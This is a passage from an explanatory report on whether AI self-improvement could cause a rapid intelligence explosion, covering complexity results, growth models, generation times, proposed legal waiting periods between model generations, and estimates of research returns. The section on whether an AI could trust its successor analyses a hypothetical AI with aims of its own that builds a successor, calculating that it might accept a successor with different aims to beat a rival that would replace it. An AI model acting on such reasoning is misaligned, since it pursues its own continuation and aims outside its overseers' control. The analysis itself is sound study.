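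P versus NP remains open, because 2^o(n) can still be far larger than any polynomial. Brunner and colleagues also point to an older assumption that survives, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. Under this hypothesis, for every constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves SAT, the version of the puzzle with conditions of any length, in O(2^(L^(1−ε))) time, where L is the length of the input. The new algorithms don't contradict this because they shrink the exponent by a smaller factor than any fixed positive power of L. Brunner and colleagues show that most of the limits based on ETH survive in a slightly weaker form. Some problems may not have become easier at all. For example, *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) considers problems in which the chosen points of a network must all connect. The natural way to rewrite one of these for a SAT algorithm uses about n log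 n variables, and the extra log n factor more than cancels the new saving.

An AI therefore gains no useful speed from the refutation. The refutation mainly weakens confidence in arguments from hardness, because theorists had derived hundreds and perhaps thousands of results from ETH, and a machine refuted it. P ≠ NP is a much weaker assumption with a longer record behind it, and it may well be true. Earlier in 2026, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Respect the P v NP Problem* that he expected no proof either way in his lifetime, from people or machines. But anyone who uses P ≠ NP to rule out FOOM still relies on a conjecture, and even a proof would not answer any of the replies about worst cases.

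### A proven floor for matrix multiplication

A second result from that autumn set a limit concerning matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the arithmetic in today's AI systems. The schoolbook method multiplies two n × n matrices in about n^3 steps. If each matrix is cut into four blocks, this method uses eight block multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to use only seven. His method also works inside each block, and then inside the smaller blocks, so each doubling of n multiplies the work by seven instead of eight. This reduces the total to about n^2.81 steps.

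The *exponent of matrix multiplication*, ω, is the lowest power of n that methods for multiplying n × n matrices can get arbitrarily close to. By 2026 mathematicians had lowered the best known upper bound on ω to 2.371177. In October OpenAI proved that ω is at most 9/4, and *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) showed that this holds in every number system with ordinary addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. OpenAI's proof didn't give an explicit algorithm, so *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) constructed one. The algorithm combines polynomials so that most of the unwanted terms cancel, then uses the freed space to fit in part of another product. This lets c multiplications compute c + 1 full products and part of one more, and repeating the process produces a more powerful relative of Strassen's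 method.

On 24 November OpenAI released a 111-page proof of the other half, that no method can have an exponent below 9/4, and a computer-checked version of part of the proof. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) points out that an exponent of 9/4 contradicts the long-standing conjecture that computers could multiply matrices almost as fast as they can write down the entries. The table gives the number of steps for each exponent, ignoring constant factors.

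| Method | Exponent | Steps for n = 10,000 | Steps for n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 3 | 10^12 | 10^18 |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 10^11.2 | 10^16.8 |
| Best bound before October 2026 | 2.37 | 10^9.5 | 10^14.2 |
| Proven optimum | 2.25 | 10^9 | 10^13.5 |
| Former conjecture | 2 | 10^8 | 10^12 |

At n = 10,000, the new exponent saves a factor of about 3 over the previous record and 1,000 over the schoolbook method. But if the new method's constant factor is also 1,000, it only ties with the schoolbook method. Pass calls his algorithm "galactic", meaning its constants are too large for anyone to run it. A programmer who makes the schoolbook method run twice as fast on a real chip does more for AI in practice than this algorithm.

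A proven lower bound, by contrast, limits every future AI as well. If the exponent can't go below 9/4, no superintelligence will find a general method with an exponent of 2.2. The bound also rules out an exponent of 2, which would have cut the number of operations by another factor of ten at n = 10,000, ignoring constants. However, the bound applies only to exact multiplication of arbitrary matrices. An AI could skip entries that are zero, use less precise numbers, or design a successor that needs fewer matrix multiplications, since the bound doesn't determine how many a mind needs.

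### Could an AI trust its successor?

Another objection is that a careful AI might not dare to improve itself. An AI with aims of its own has a reason to make sure that its successor shares them, because a more capable successor with different aims might work against it. But by Rice's theorem, no program can check the behaviour of every possible successor.

An AI that insisted on proof also couldn't approve in advance all the reasoning of a successor that used the same axioms. To do so, it would have to prove that anything provable from those axioms is true. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system of axioms that covers basic arithmetic can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The AI could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

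The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed an AI of this careful kind, the Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Zhang and colleagues report that builders of working self-improving systems have dropped the proof requirement and use statistical tests instead. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, rewrites its own code and uses external benchmarks to check whether the new version is better.

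Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works on every program, but an AI can choose a successor that is easy to check. It might replace one of its search routines with a faster one and prove that the two always give the same answer. Its aims would stay the same, as they would if it ran on more chips.

Larger gains would probably need changes that nobody can prove safe, such as training a new neural network from scratch, so the AI would have to rely on tests. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked the ways of checking an improvement, from formal proof at the top to an AI's own opinion of its work at the bottom. Self-improvement worked best where the checks were strongest, as in code and mathematics, where a computer can test the answer. Aims are hard to test this way, since a successor with different aims might behave identically in every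 test. A cautious AI could therefore be confident that its successor was a better programmer but quite unsure of the successor's aims.

An AI might still build a successor even if the successor might not share its aims. Suppose the AI expects a rival to replace it soon, and gives itself a 10 per cent chance of achieving its aims as it is. A successor would have a 60 per cent chance of success and an 80 per cent chance of sharing those aims. Building the successor raises the AI's chance to 48 per cent, even if it counts every successor with different aims as a total failure.

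The objection also assumes that the AI has lasting aims, thinks about protecting them, and can decide whether anyone builds a successor. An AI without such aims would have nothing to protect, and if an AI were reluctant to build its successor, a company could build it instead. AI companies already train new models without proof of what aims those models will have. Caution would matter more for how fast the AI improves. If it tested each new version for two weeks before letting that version design the next, ten rounds would take at least 20 weeks, which rules out a FOOM in days but not one in months.

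## When self-improvement accelerates and when it fizzles

Testing each new version for two weeks limits how often an AI can improve itself. Its progress also depends on how much each version improves on the last, and on whether those gains grow or shrink as the AI becomes more capable. Economists and AI researchers study this with a short equation in which a single number determines whether growth speeds up or slows down.

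### The growth equation

Let A be an AI's ability, or the efficiency with which it uses its chips. The standard model of its growth is

dA/dt = kA^p

The left side is the speed at which A rises. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the *growth exponent* p determines how much the speed depends on A's current level. If p is 0, the AI gains the same amount every year however good it is. If p is 1, doubling A doubles the speed, as with compound interest. If p is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed.

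The table starts every case at A = 1, with k = 1 per year.

| Year | p = 0 | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 3 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 5 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 4.9 | 5.9 | 30 | 134 | 312 million |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

For p = 1.2 the solution is A = 1/(1 − 0.2t)^5. The denominator reaches zero at year five, so A exceeds every finite value before then. Mathematicians call this a *singularity*. For p = 0.8 the solution is A = (1 + 0.2t)^5, which keeps rising for ever, but its growth rate falls from 100 per cent a year at the start to 50 per cent by year five.

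In economists' terms, p is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in an input. With p = 1.2, an AI that is 1 per cent better makes progress 1.2 per cent faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes growth as fizzling out if the elasticity is below 1 and as self-sustaining acceleration if it is above 1. At exactly 1, which the paper calls a knife-edge, growth is exponential.

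A loop that fizzles in this sense can still speed up progress a lot. At p = 0.8, A reaches 19 in four years, compared with 5 without feedback. Burtsev simulated a case in which the loop never becomes self-amplifying, but superintelligence still arrived after 74 years instead of 96. He chose the settings for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts.

No value of p makes growth stop, so the equation can't describe a loop as weak as one that gains 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5, and so on. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives another example, in which the improvement is only the logarithm of the amount of thinking. In base ten, a million units of thinking produce an improvement of 6. Adding those 6 units to the million raises the improvement to only 6.000003, and further rounds add almost nothing.

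A p above 1 doesn't guarantee speed either. If A starts at 1, it reaches the asymptote after 1/((p − 1)k) years. With p = 1.2, that takes five years if k is 1 per year, but 50 years if k is 0.1. The exponent determines whether the loop sustains itself, but a FOOM also needs a large k.

### Where the exponent comes from

Economists had a model of research long before anyone applied it to AI. In the version that Charles Jones published in 1995, technology improves at the rate

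dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

where L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. Twice as many researchers usually make less than twice the progress, because some do the same work and all have to coordinate. If λ is 0.6, doubling the workforce multiplies progress by only about 1.5. The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth the same workforce can achieve by about a quarter.

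With a fixed human workforce, p is 1 − β, which is below 1, so progress fizzles. AI can change this because better software also supplies more researchers. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord sets out the derivation. Suppose AIs do all the research. The amount of labour is then the stock of computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

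dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If the stock of chips stays fixed, everything except the power of A is constant, and p = 1 + λ − β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, p is 1.2, and self-improvement accelerates. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.5, p is 0.8, and it fizzles even though AI does all the work. Full automation is therefore not sufficient for acceleration if ideas get harder to find quickly enough. Cunningham and colleagues cite Good's 1965 argument as an example of assuming that it is.

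Many forecasts use a ratio, r = λ/β, instead of p. Suppose research labour L and software efficiency A both grow at steady percentage rates. A's growth rate is δL^λ/A^β, so L^λ and A^β must grow by the same factor. When L doubles, L^λ rises by a factor of 2^λ, so A must rise by a factor of 2^(λ/β). Cumulative research effort also doubles in that time, so r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. If AIs do the research, one doubling of efficiency doubles the labour, and that labour yields r further doublings.

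The numbers p and r give the same test for whether growth accelerates. Since β is positive, each is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. Whether r is above 1 for AI research has to be measured.

Papers use the letter r for different quantities. Ord uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use it for the ratio λ/β, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls their "returns-to-software parameter". The two are always on the same side of 1, but confusing them can change a forecast greatly. With an exponent of 1.2, A reaches 3,125 in four years in the table above. With a ratio of 1.2, where λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the exponent is only 1.1 and A reaches 165 in the same time.

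### What the derivation leaves out

In this derivation, A measures efficiency, so a higher A means more AI researchers of the same quality. Ord therefore calls the result a labour explosion and says there is still no model of an actual intelligence explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* objects that such models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT models. If some problems need a better researcher, a million copies of a mediocre one may not help. So the paper also tracks capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

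Ord thinks the same gap may lead the model to underestimate an explosion. An AI that can make itself run more efficiently can also work on making itself smarter, and it would presumably do whatever helped most.

Cunningham and colleagues address the gap by splitting the loop into two links: better algorithms make an AI more capable, and a more capable AI finds better algorithms faster. The strength of the loop is the product of the two elasticities. Suppose algorithms that are 1 per cent better raise capability by 0.5 per cent, and 1 per cent more capability speeds up research by 0.8 per cent. The loop then contributes 0.4. If β is 0.5, existing algorithms contribute another 0.5 directly, for a total of 0.9, and growth fizzles. A large enough increase in either elasticity would push the total above 1.

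Self-improvement can also slow down later if research hits a bottleneck. If every new idea needs an experiment on thousands of chips, an AI that has ideas ten times faster soon won't have enough chips to test them all, and making it more capable will do little to speed up research. A shortage of human judgement or good training data could have the same effect.

### Why infinite growth needs ever shorter turns

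The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI research happens in rounds. A developer designs a model, trains it, and only then uses it to help make the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the *generation time*, and his August 2026 paper argues that most models of intelligence explosions have neglected it.

Yudkowsky's account of the first nuclear reactor shows how much generation time can matter. When Enrico Fermi's team started the reactor in Chicago in December 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more. The reaction therefore doubled about every 1,150 generations, which took two minutes. Generations were that slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons are released late, when the fragments of split atoms break down. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had given a ratio of 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every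 tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast.

Ord proves a theorem about when growth in turns can reach infinity by a finite date. Let T_n be the time that the nth turn takes, and A_n the AI's ability after it. Growth has a singularity if and only if both of these hold:

- The total T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … is finite.
- A_n eventually passes every finite level.

The proof is short. If the total time is infinite, only finitely many turns fit before any given date, and their finite gains have a finite sum. If A_n never passes some level, the AI stays at or below that level even after infinitely many turns. But if the total time is finite and A_n eventually passes every finite level, infinitely many turns finish within that time, and A passes every finite level by then.

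The first condition is hard to meet, because the turns have to shrink towards zero quickly. Turns of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do not shrink fast enough, because their total grows without limit, though slowly. About 12,000 of them would fit in the first ten years. The second condition is much easier to meet, since it allows the gains to get smaller. It is enough for A to grow by 1 in the first turn, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on.

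Ord illustrates this with two loops. In the first, the nth turn takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. This loop has no singularity, but if A starts at 1, it reaches 2,048 in under two years and a number with more than 600 digits a few months later. In the second, the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A. This loop does have a singularity, but from the same starting point A takes about a century to reach infinity and grows very little for most of that time. Ruling out a singularity therefore doesn't rule out FOOM, which needs only a very large finite gain in a short time.

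Growth can also be faster than exponential without ending in a singularity. In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, all faster-than-exponential growth ends in a vertical asymptote, but this is not true in general. Ord gives the example of an AI measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If that pattern continued, the measure would rise about 310-fold in a year but never reach infinity.

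### Solomonoff's four years

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff worked out an early case in which each turn takes less time than the last. In Ord's simplified version, the speed of computers doubles every two years while people do the research. When AIs take over, their first doubling also takes two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or four years, at which point computing speed is infinite.

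This goes wrong in the last few months, when the tenth doubling would take about a day and a half and the twentieth two minutes. Nobody can design, build and install a new kind of chip in two minutes, however fast the designers think.

The original paper, Solomonoff (1985), *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, was more careful. He assumed that the price of computing would halve every four years with human researchers alone, and every two years once AI had doubled the research community. If enough money was spent on AI researchers to match the whole human community within a year, at starting prices, his equations reached infinity after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending, they took about 11 years, and with a hundredth, a little over 21. Solomonoff thought the equations would break down before reaching infinity, but he still considered growth of at least 100-fold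 very likely in the 11-year case.

If no doubling in the simplified version can take less than three months, speed still doubles three times by the middle of year four, and then doubles every three months. It has risen 32-fold by the end of year four, when the original version reaches infinity, and 512-fold a year later. From then on it grows 16-fold a year, which is extremely fast but still ordinary exponential growth.

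In Ord's rough forecast, growth is exponential while people do the research, then becomes faster than exponential as AI shortens each round of improvement. It settles into a much steeper exponential once the rounds can't get any shorter, and finally levels off as improvements run out. How short a round can get depends on what the AI is improving. Developing a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades, while finding a better way to train a model takes months. An AI can rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. But Ord doubts that repeatedly rewriting the scaffold would bring much improvement if the model inside it stayed the same.

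A minimum generation time limits growth to an exponential only if each turn multiplies A by about the same factor. If each turn instead adds A² to A, then A grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3.3 million in five turns, which takes 15 months if each turn lasts three months.

Burtsev's model includes a related limit. Its reproduction number compares how much a gain in AI capability helps further research with how much harder research has become. An extra gain can't multiply by more than this number in each development cycle, however much effort a developer adds. If the number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, an extra gain can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year. With two-week cycles, the limit is about 38,000-fold.

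### A compulsory wait between generations

Governments could require a minimum delay by law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes legislation that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After a company trains a model with significantly greater capabilities, it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve future ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic will try a 14-day version on itself, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) in Axios.

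If each new model doubled A and the wait were the only delay, A could grow at most 17-fold a year with a 90-day wait, 68-fold with a 60-day wait, and about 70 million-fold with a 14-day wait. Training and testing also take time, so real turns would be longer. Still, a 14-day wait does much less than a 60- or 90-day wait to rule out a FOOM that takes months.

Amodei describes the wait as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". A control rod in a reactor absorbs neutrons, so each neutron produces fewer new ones. The wait would work more like Fermi's late neutrons, because each generation could improve as much as before but would take longer to produce the next.

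The wait might not delay powerful AI by much. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests this in a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, both less than the "extra year or two" Amodei had written of buying. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates aren't independent, since they come from the same group's modelling.

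The delay is small because a company can carry on research with its previous model while it waits to use the new one. If A doubles every year, a model from 60 days ago is only 11 per cent worse than the newest. If A doubles every month, the older model is only about a quarter as good. Waiting therefore slows research a little at today's speeds and much more during an explosion, which is when a floor matters.

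A single pause has even less effect. Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve security and alignment. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks that estimate is slightly too low. Adopting the 14-day wait for every model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, because it slows each cycle of self-improvement.

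All these estimates depend on how strictly the rule applies. Lifland assumed that it would cover every small improvement, which he acknowledged was generous. If it covered only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, a company could try to avoid it by advancing in steps too small to count.

### What a short record can show

Even a few years of good data might not show which kind of growth is under way. In the first table, A after one year is 2.5, 2.7 or 3.1, depending on p. Measures of AI ability are too rough to separate these values clearly, but by year four the highest of the three values is more than 160 times the lowest.

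Better data would help only partly, because p can change. Cunningham and colleagues expect bottlenecks to end some periods of acceleration, which they call growth spurts. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence in less than six months, compared with 72 years without feedback. The loop would look self-sustaining until it neared the ceiling he built into the model, where it stops amplifying itself. Progress can also speed up after years of slowing if a new kind of AI design opens up easy improvements.

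Ord argues that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm a singularity nor rule one out, because whether growth reaches infinity depends on the whole curve, including parts that nobody has reached yet. He still thinks an elasticity above 1 is some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 is some evidence against it. Burtsev adds that rapid progress alone is poor evidence of a self-amplifying loop, because it could come from more money and chips. A loop that has only just become self-amplifying may also be too slow to notice.

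The value of p also depends on the scale used to measure ability. Chess ratings rise by 400 points when a player's odds against a fixed opponent improve tenfold. A program that gains 100 points every year has a steadily rising rating, but its odds multiply by 1.8 every year, which is exponential growth. So p is 0 when measured by rating and 1 when measured by odds. Ord shows that switching to a logarithmic scale like this can't create or remove a singularity, though it can change whether growth looks faster than exponential.

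Some measures can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. If an AI makes a mistake once in ten hours of work, then once in a hundred, and then never, its average time between mistakes has become infinite. But the AI has only become perfectly reliable at those tasks, and it might still be unable to learn a new job.

Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. If the generation time fell from six months to three months and then to six weeks, that would be a warning even if nobody could agree on how to measure intelligence. The reports would also show how close generation times were to a lower limit.

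None of these tests would detect a one-time speed-up. Suppose AI software doubles in efficiency every year when people do the research, and then AI makes the research ten times faster but never speeds it up further. Efficiency now doubles about every five weeks and rises about 1,000-fold in a year. The growth rate stays constant after the initial jump, so there is no further acceleration and no asymptote. But a six-month safety study would now span what used to be five years of progress, and its results would describe an AI about 30 times less efficient than the one in use when the study ended.

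## Whether measured returns to AI research are high enough

Any AI that is good at research could cause a one-time speed-up, but the loop sustains itself only if the returns ratio r is above 1, meaning that each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI software. Nobody has yet seen AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so economists estimate r from years when people did nearly all of it. They divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles every year and effort doubles every two years, r is 2.

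Most of these estimates concern a *software intelligence explosion*, in which better algorithms drive the acceleration while the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed. This version is closest to FOOM, since factories can add few chips within a few weeks.

### Estimates from chess, images and language

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, of the research organisation Epoch AI, studied chess programs in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Ho and Whitfill covered image recognition and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Davidson and Houlden relied on image recognition in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

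| What improved | Best estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
| Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |

Efficiency means how little computing power a system needs to reach a fixed standard, such as a given strength at chess or a given accuracy at labelling photographs. Economists often measure research effort by the number of researchers in the field. Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. This lends some support to the case for an explosion, because language models are the closest systems we have to the AI that would do the research. But the figures for images and language mostly describe the computing power needed to train a system, while the size of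 an AI workforce depends on the computing power needed to run each system.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson adjusted earlier estimates of this kind. They thought r might be up to twice as high if it included improvements developers make after training, such as better prompts and tools. It might double again if it included new abilities, which a measure of computing cost mostly misses. This gave a range of about 1 to 4, which they lowered to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had more chips to experiment with every year and AIs on fixed hardware would not. Each adjustment is a guess, and each is large enough that it could change the forecast from a fizzle to an explosion or the reverse.

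Eth and Davidson illustrate the loop with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. The first two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so the same chips can now run two AIs. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If the second and third take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the doublings last 2 months, 1.5 months and about five weeks, and if the pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but in the second the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

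For real AI, they suppose that software efficiency doubles about every six months today and would double in perhaps one month once AI did all the research. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but software still becomes about 30 times more efficient in the first ten months. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

The jump from six months to one assumes a very large AI workforce. The chips used to train a leading model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and Eth and Davidson expected that number to reach many millions. They also noted that the first AI able to do the work might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

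Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60 per cent chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. A "year of progress" here includes the usual gains from more chips, although in the explosion all the gains would come from software. One commenter objected that the paper should have put more stress on how crude its estimates were. The objection seems right, since simulating thousands of futures can't make the results more reliable than the handful of guesses that go into them. Even at face value, the estimates make three years of progress in one much more likely than ten, and three years in one would be slow for a FOOM.

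### Two conditions instead of one

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI replaced the single return, r, with two. One is for capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, and the other is for efficiency, how much research a chip does on those tasks. An explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough.

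Greater efficiency alone isn't enough, because the tasks left to people limit how fast research can go. Suppose AI does 90 per cent of the tasks at unlimited speed. If every task is indispensable, research can speed up at most tenfold, which happens when all the human researchers move to the remaining tenth. If progress on some tasks can partly make up for slowness on others, to the degree Tadepalli assumes, the limit is about 370-fold. Only more capable AI can raise these limits. But greater capability alone isn't enough either, because an AI that can do more tasks, but needs no less compute for each, has to divide the same chips among all of them.

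For efficiency, Tadepalli uses a growth rate of 0.92 a year, and for research staff at the leading companies 0.86. These are continuously compounded rates, so efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold. The efficiency returns are

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Each doubling of research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, when the loop needs slightly more than 2.

The 0.92 is an average of four very different measurements. The first counts for half and the others for a sixth each. The last column shows the returns each would give by itself.

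| What got cheaper | Growth rate a year | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Running freely downloadable models at a fixed score on hard science questions | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Training language models to a fixed standard | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Training image recognisers to a fixed standard | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Training language models, counting only gains that work at any scale | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The growth rate of research effort is just as uncertain. If it includes the chips that researchers use for experiments, it rises to about 1.15, and the returns fall to 0.8. Across the whole sector, research and engineering staff grew by only about 23 per cent a year, and dividing by that rate gives returns of about 4.4. Tadepalli had reasons for preferring the staff of the leading companies, whose work advances the best models, but 1.07 is clearly one of several defensible figures.

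The capability calculation starts from the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that this had doubled every 131 days since 2023, a growth rate of 1.93 a year. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Tadepalli credits 46 per cent of this growth to better software and the rest to more computing power, leaving 0.89 a year.
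2. Judging by the lengths of METR's test tasks, each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60 per cent of the work that still needed people. The share that needs people therefore shrinks 1.31 times as fast as the horizon grows, or 1.16 a year.
3. Dividing by the growth of research effort, 0.86, and by 0.39, which allows for how far tasks can stand in for one another, gives capability returns of about 3.5. The unrounded figure is 3.45.

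This result is less secure than it looks, because the 1.31 comes from only 15 tasks, which took people between four and 18.5 hours. Fitting the same curve to every task that took more than one hour gives 0.52 and lowers the capability returns to about 1.4.

Tadepalli combined these uncertainties by drawing all six inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times. The middle 95 per cent of estimated returns ran from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of draws. Only the efficiency return was below 1 in 37 per cent, only the capability return was in 7 per cent, and both were in the remaining 7 per cent.

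Tadepalli says that the 49 per cent is not the chance of an explosion. The ranges reflect how much published estimates disagree, and the data describe past AI development rather than the AI of a future explosion. The model also leaves out the chips needed for experiments. But it may also understate AI's contribution, because it counts an AI with better research judgement than any person only as a more efficient worker and never lets AI take over the last few tasks.

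The simulation shows where better data would help. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24 per cent. An explosion occurred in none of the draws where efficiency progress was in its slowest fifth and in 85 per cent of those where it was in its fastest fifth.

The interval for efficiency includes very different outcomes. Suppose AI does all the research, capability is no obstacle, and the first doubling takes a month, as in Eth and Davidson's example. At 0.45, software becomes about ten times as efficient in the first year. At 1.07, it becomes roughly 110,000 times as efficient, and at 2.52, the number of doublings approaches infinity in under three months.

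### Fifteen per cent a point

Cunningham and colleagues asked in September 2026 whether AI already contributes enough for the loop to sustain itself. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In their version, the product of three numbers has to exceed 1 for the loop to sustain itself.

The first number is the return to research. They estimated that algorithms become three times as efficient each year while researchers and chips also triple, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. The third number is how much better algorithms raise the index. Multiplying training compute by about 2.7 goes with a gain of 6.5 points, and they assumed that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The number in between is x, the proportional gain in research productivity for each extra point. The condition is

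1 × x × 6.5 > 1

so x has to be above 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. To see why, suppose algorithms double in efficiency. By the same rule this adds 4.5 points, and at 15 per cent a point, research effort roughly doubles too. That is just enough to produce the next doubling in the same time.

To estimate x, Cunningham and colleagues compared two of Anthropic's models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made programmers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers had meanwhile reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9 per cent a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). A gain of 15 per cent a point would have required roughly a tenfold increase over the same 16 points.

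The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it comes from people's impressions of their own work, and faster staff don't speed up the chips that run their experiments. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only about 4 per cent per point.

But the threshold could also be too high. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) estimates that AI software as a whole becomes ten times as efficient each year. Using ten instead of three raises the return to research to 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which a fourfold gain would pass. The 9 per cent is also an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful. If all the gain came with the last eight points, the figure was 19 per cent a point by the end. Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure has been rising, and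 they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

The two calibrations conflict less than they appear to. They have almost the same return to human research, 1.07 in one and 1 in the other. Tadepalli works out what would eventually happen if past trends in efficiency and capability continued, while Cunningham and colleagues measure how much AI adds to research now. So the feedback loop could be too weak for an intelligence explosion in 2026 but strong enough later, once AI does most of the research.

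### Can thinking replace experiments?

A shortage of chips for experiments could hold back even a very large AI workforce. We can't tell from the historical estimates of r whether it would, because chips and researchers both multiplied during the years those estimates cover.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, trace the problem to the *elasticity of substitution* between research labour and computing power, written σ (sigma), which measures how easily one can replace the other. Their conditions for a software explosion are below, where γ (gamma) is computing power's weight in research.

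| σ | What it means | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Labour replaces compute easily | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | Labour replaces compute, with shrinking effect | (1 − γ) × r above 1 |
| Below 1 | The scarcer input sets the limit | Ideas get easier to find as software improves |

The last condition is very demanding. If it held, even a fixed team of people would make faster and faster progress without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. The middle condition is also hard to meet. Ho and Whitfill put computing power's weight at about two-thirds, so r would have to be above 3. Their own estimate of r for language models is 1.89, which this weight reduces to an effective 0.63.

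Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from what AI companies buy. If labour and computing power are easy to swap, then when computing power gets cheaper relative to wages, a company should buy much more of it per employee. They checked this using 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They estimated a σ of 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace computing power.

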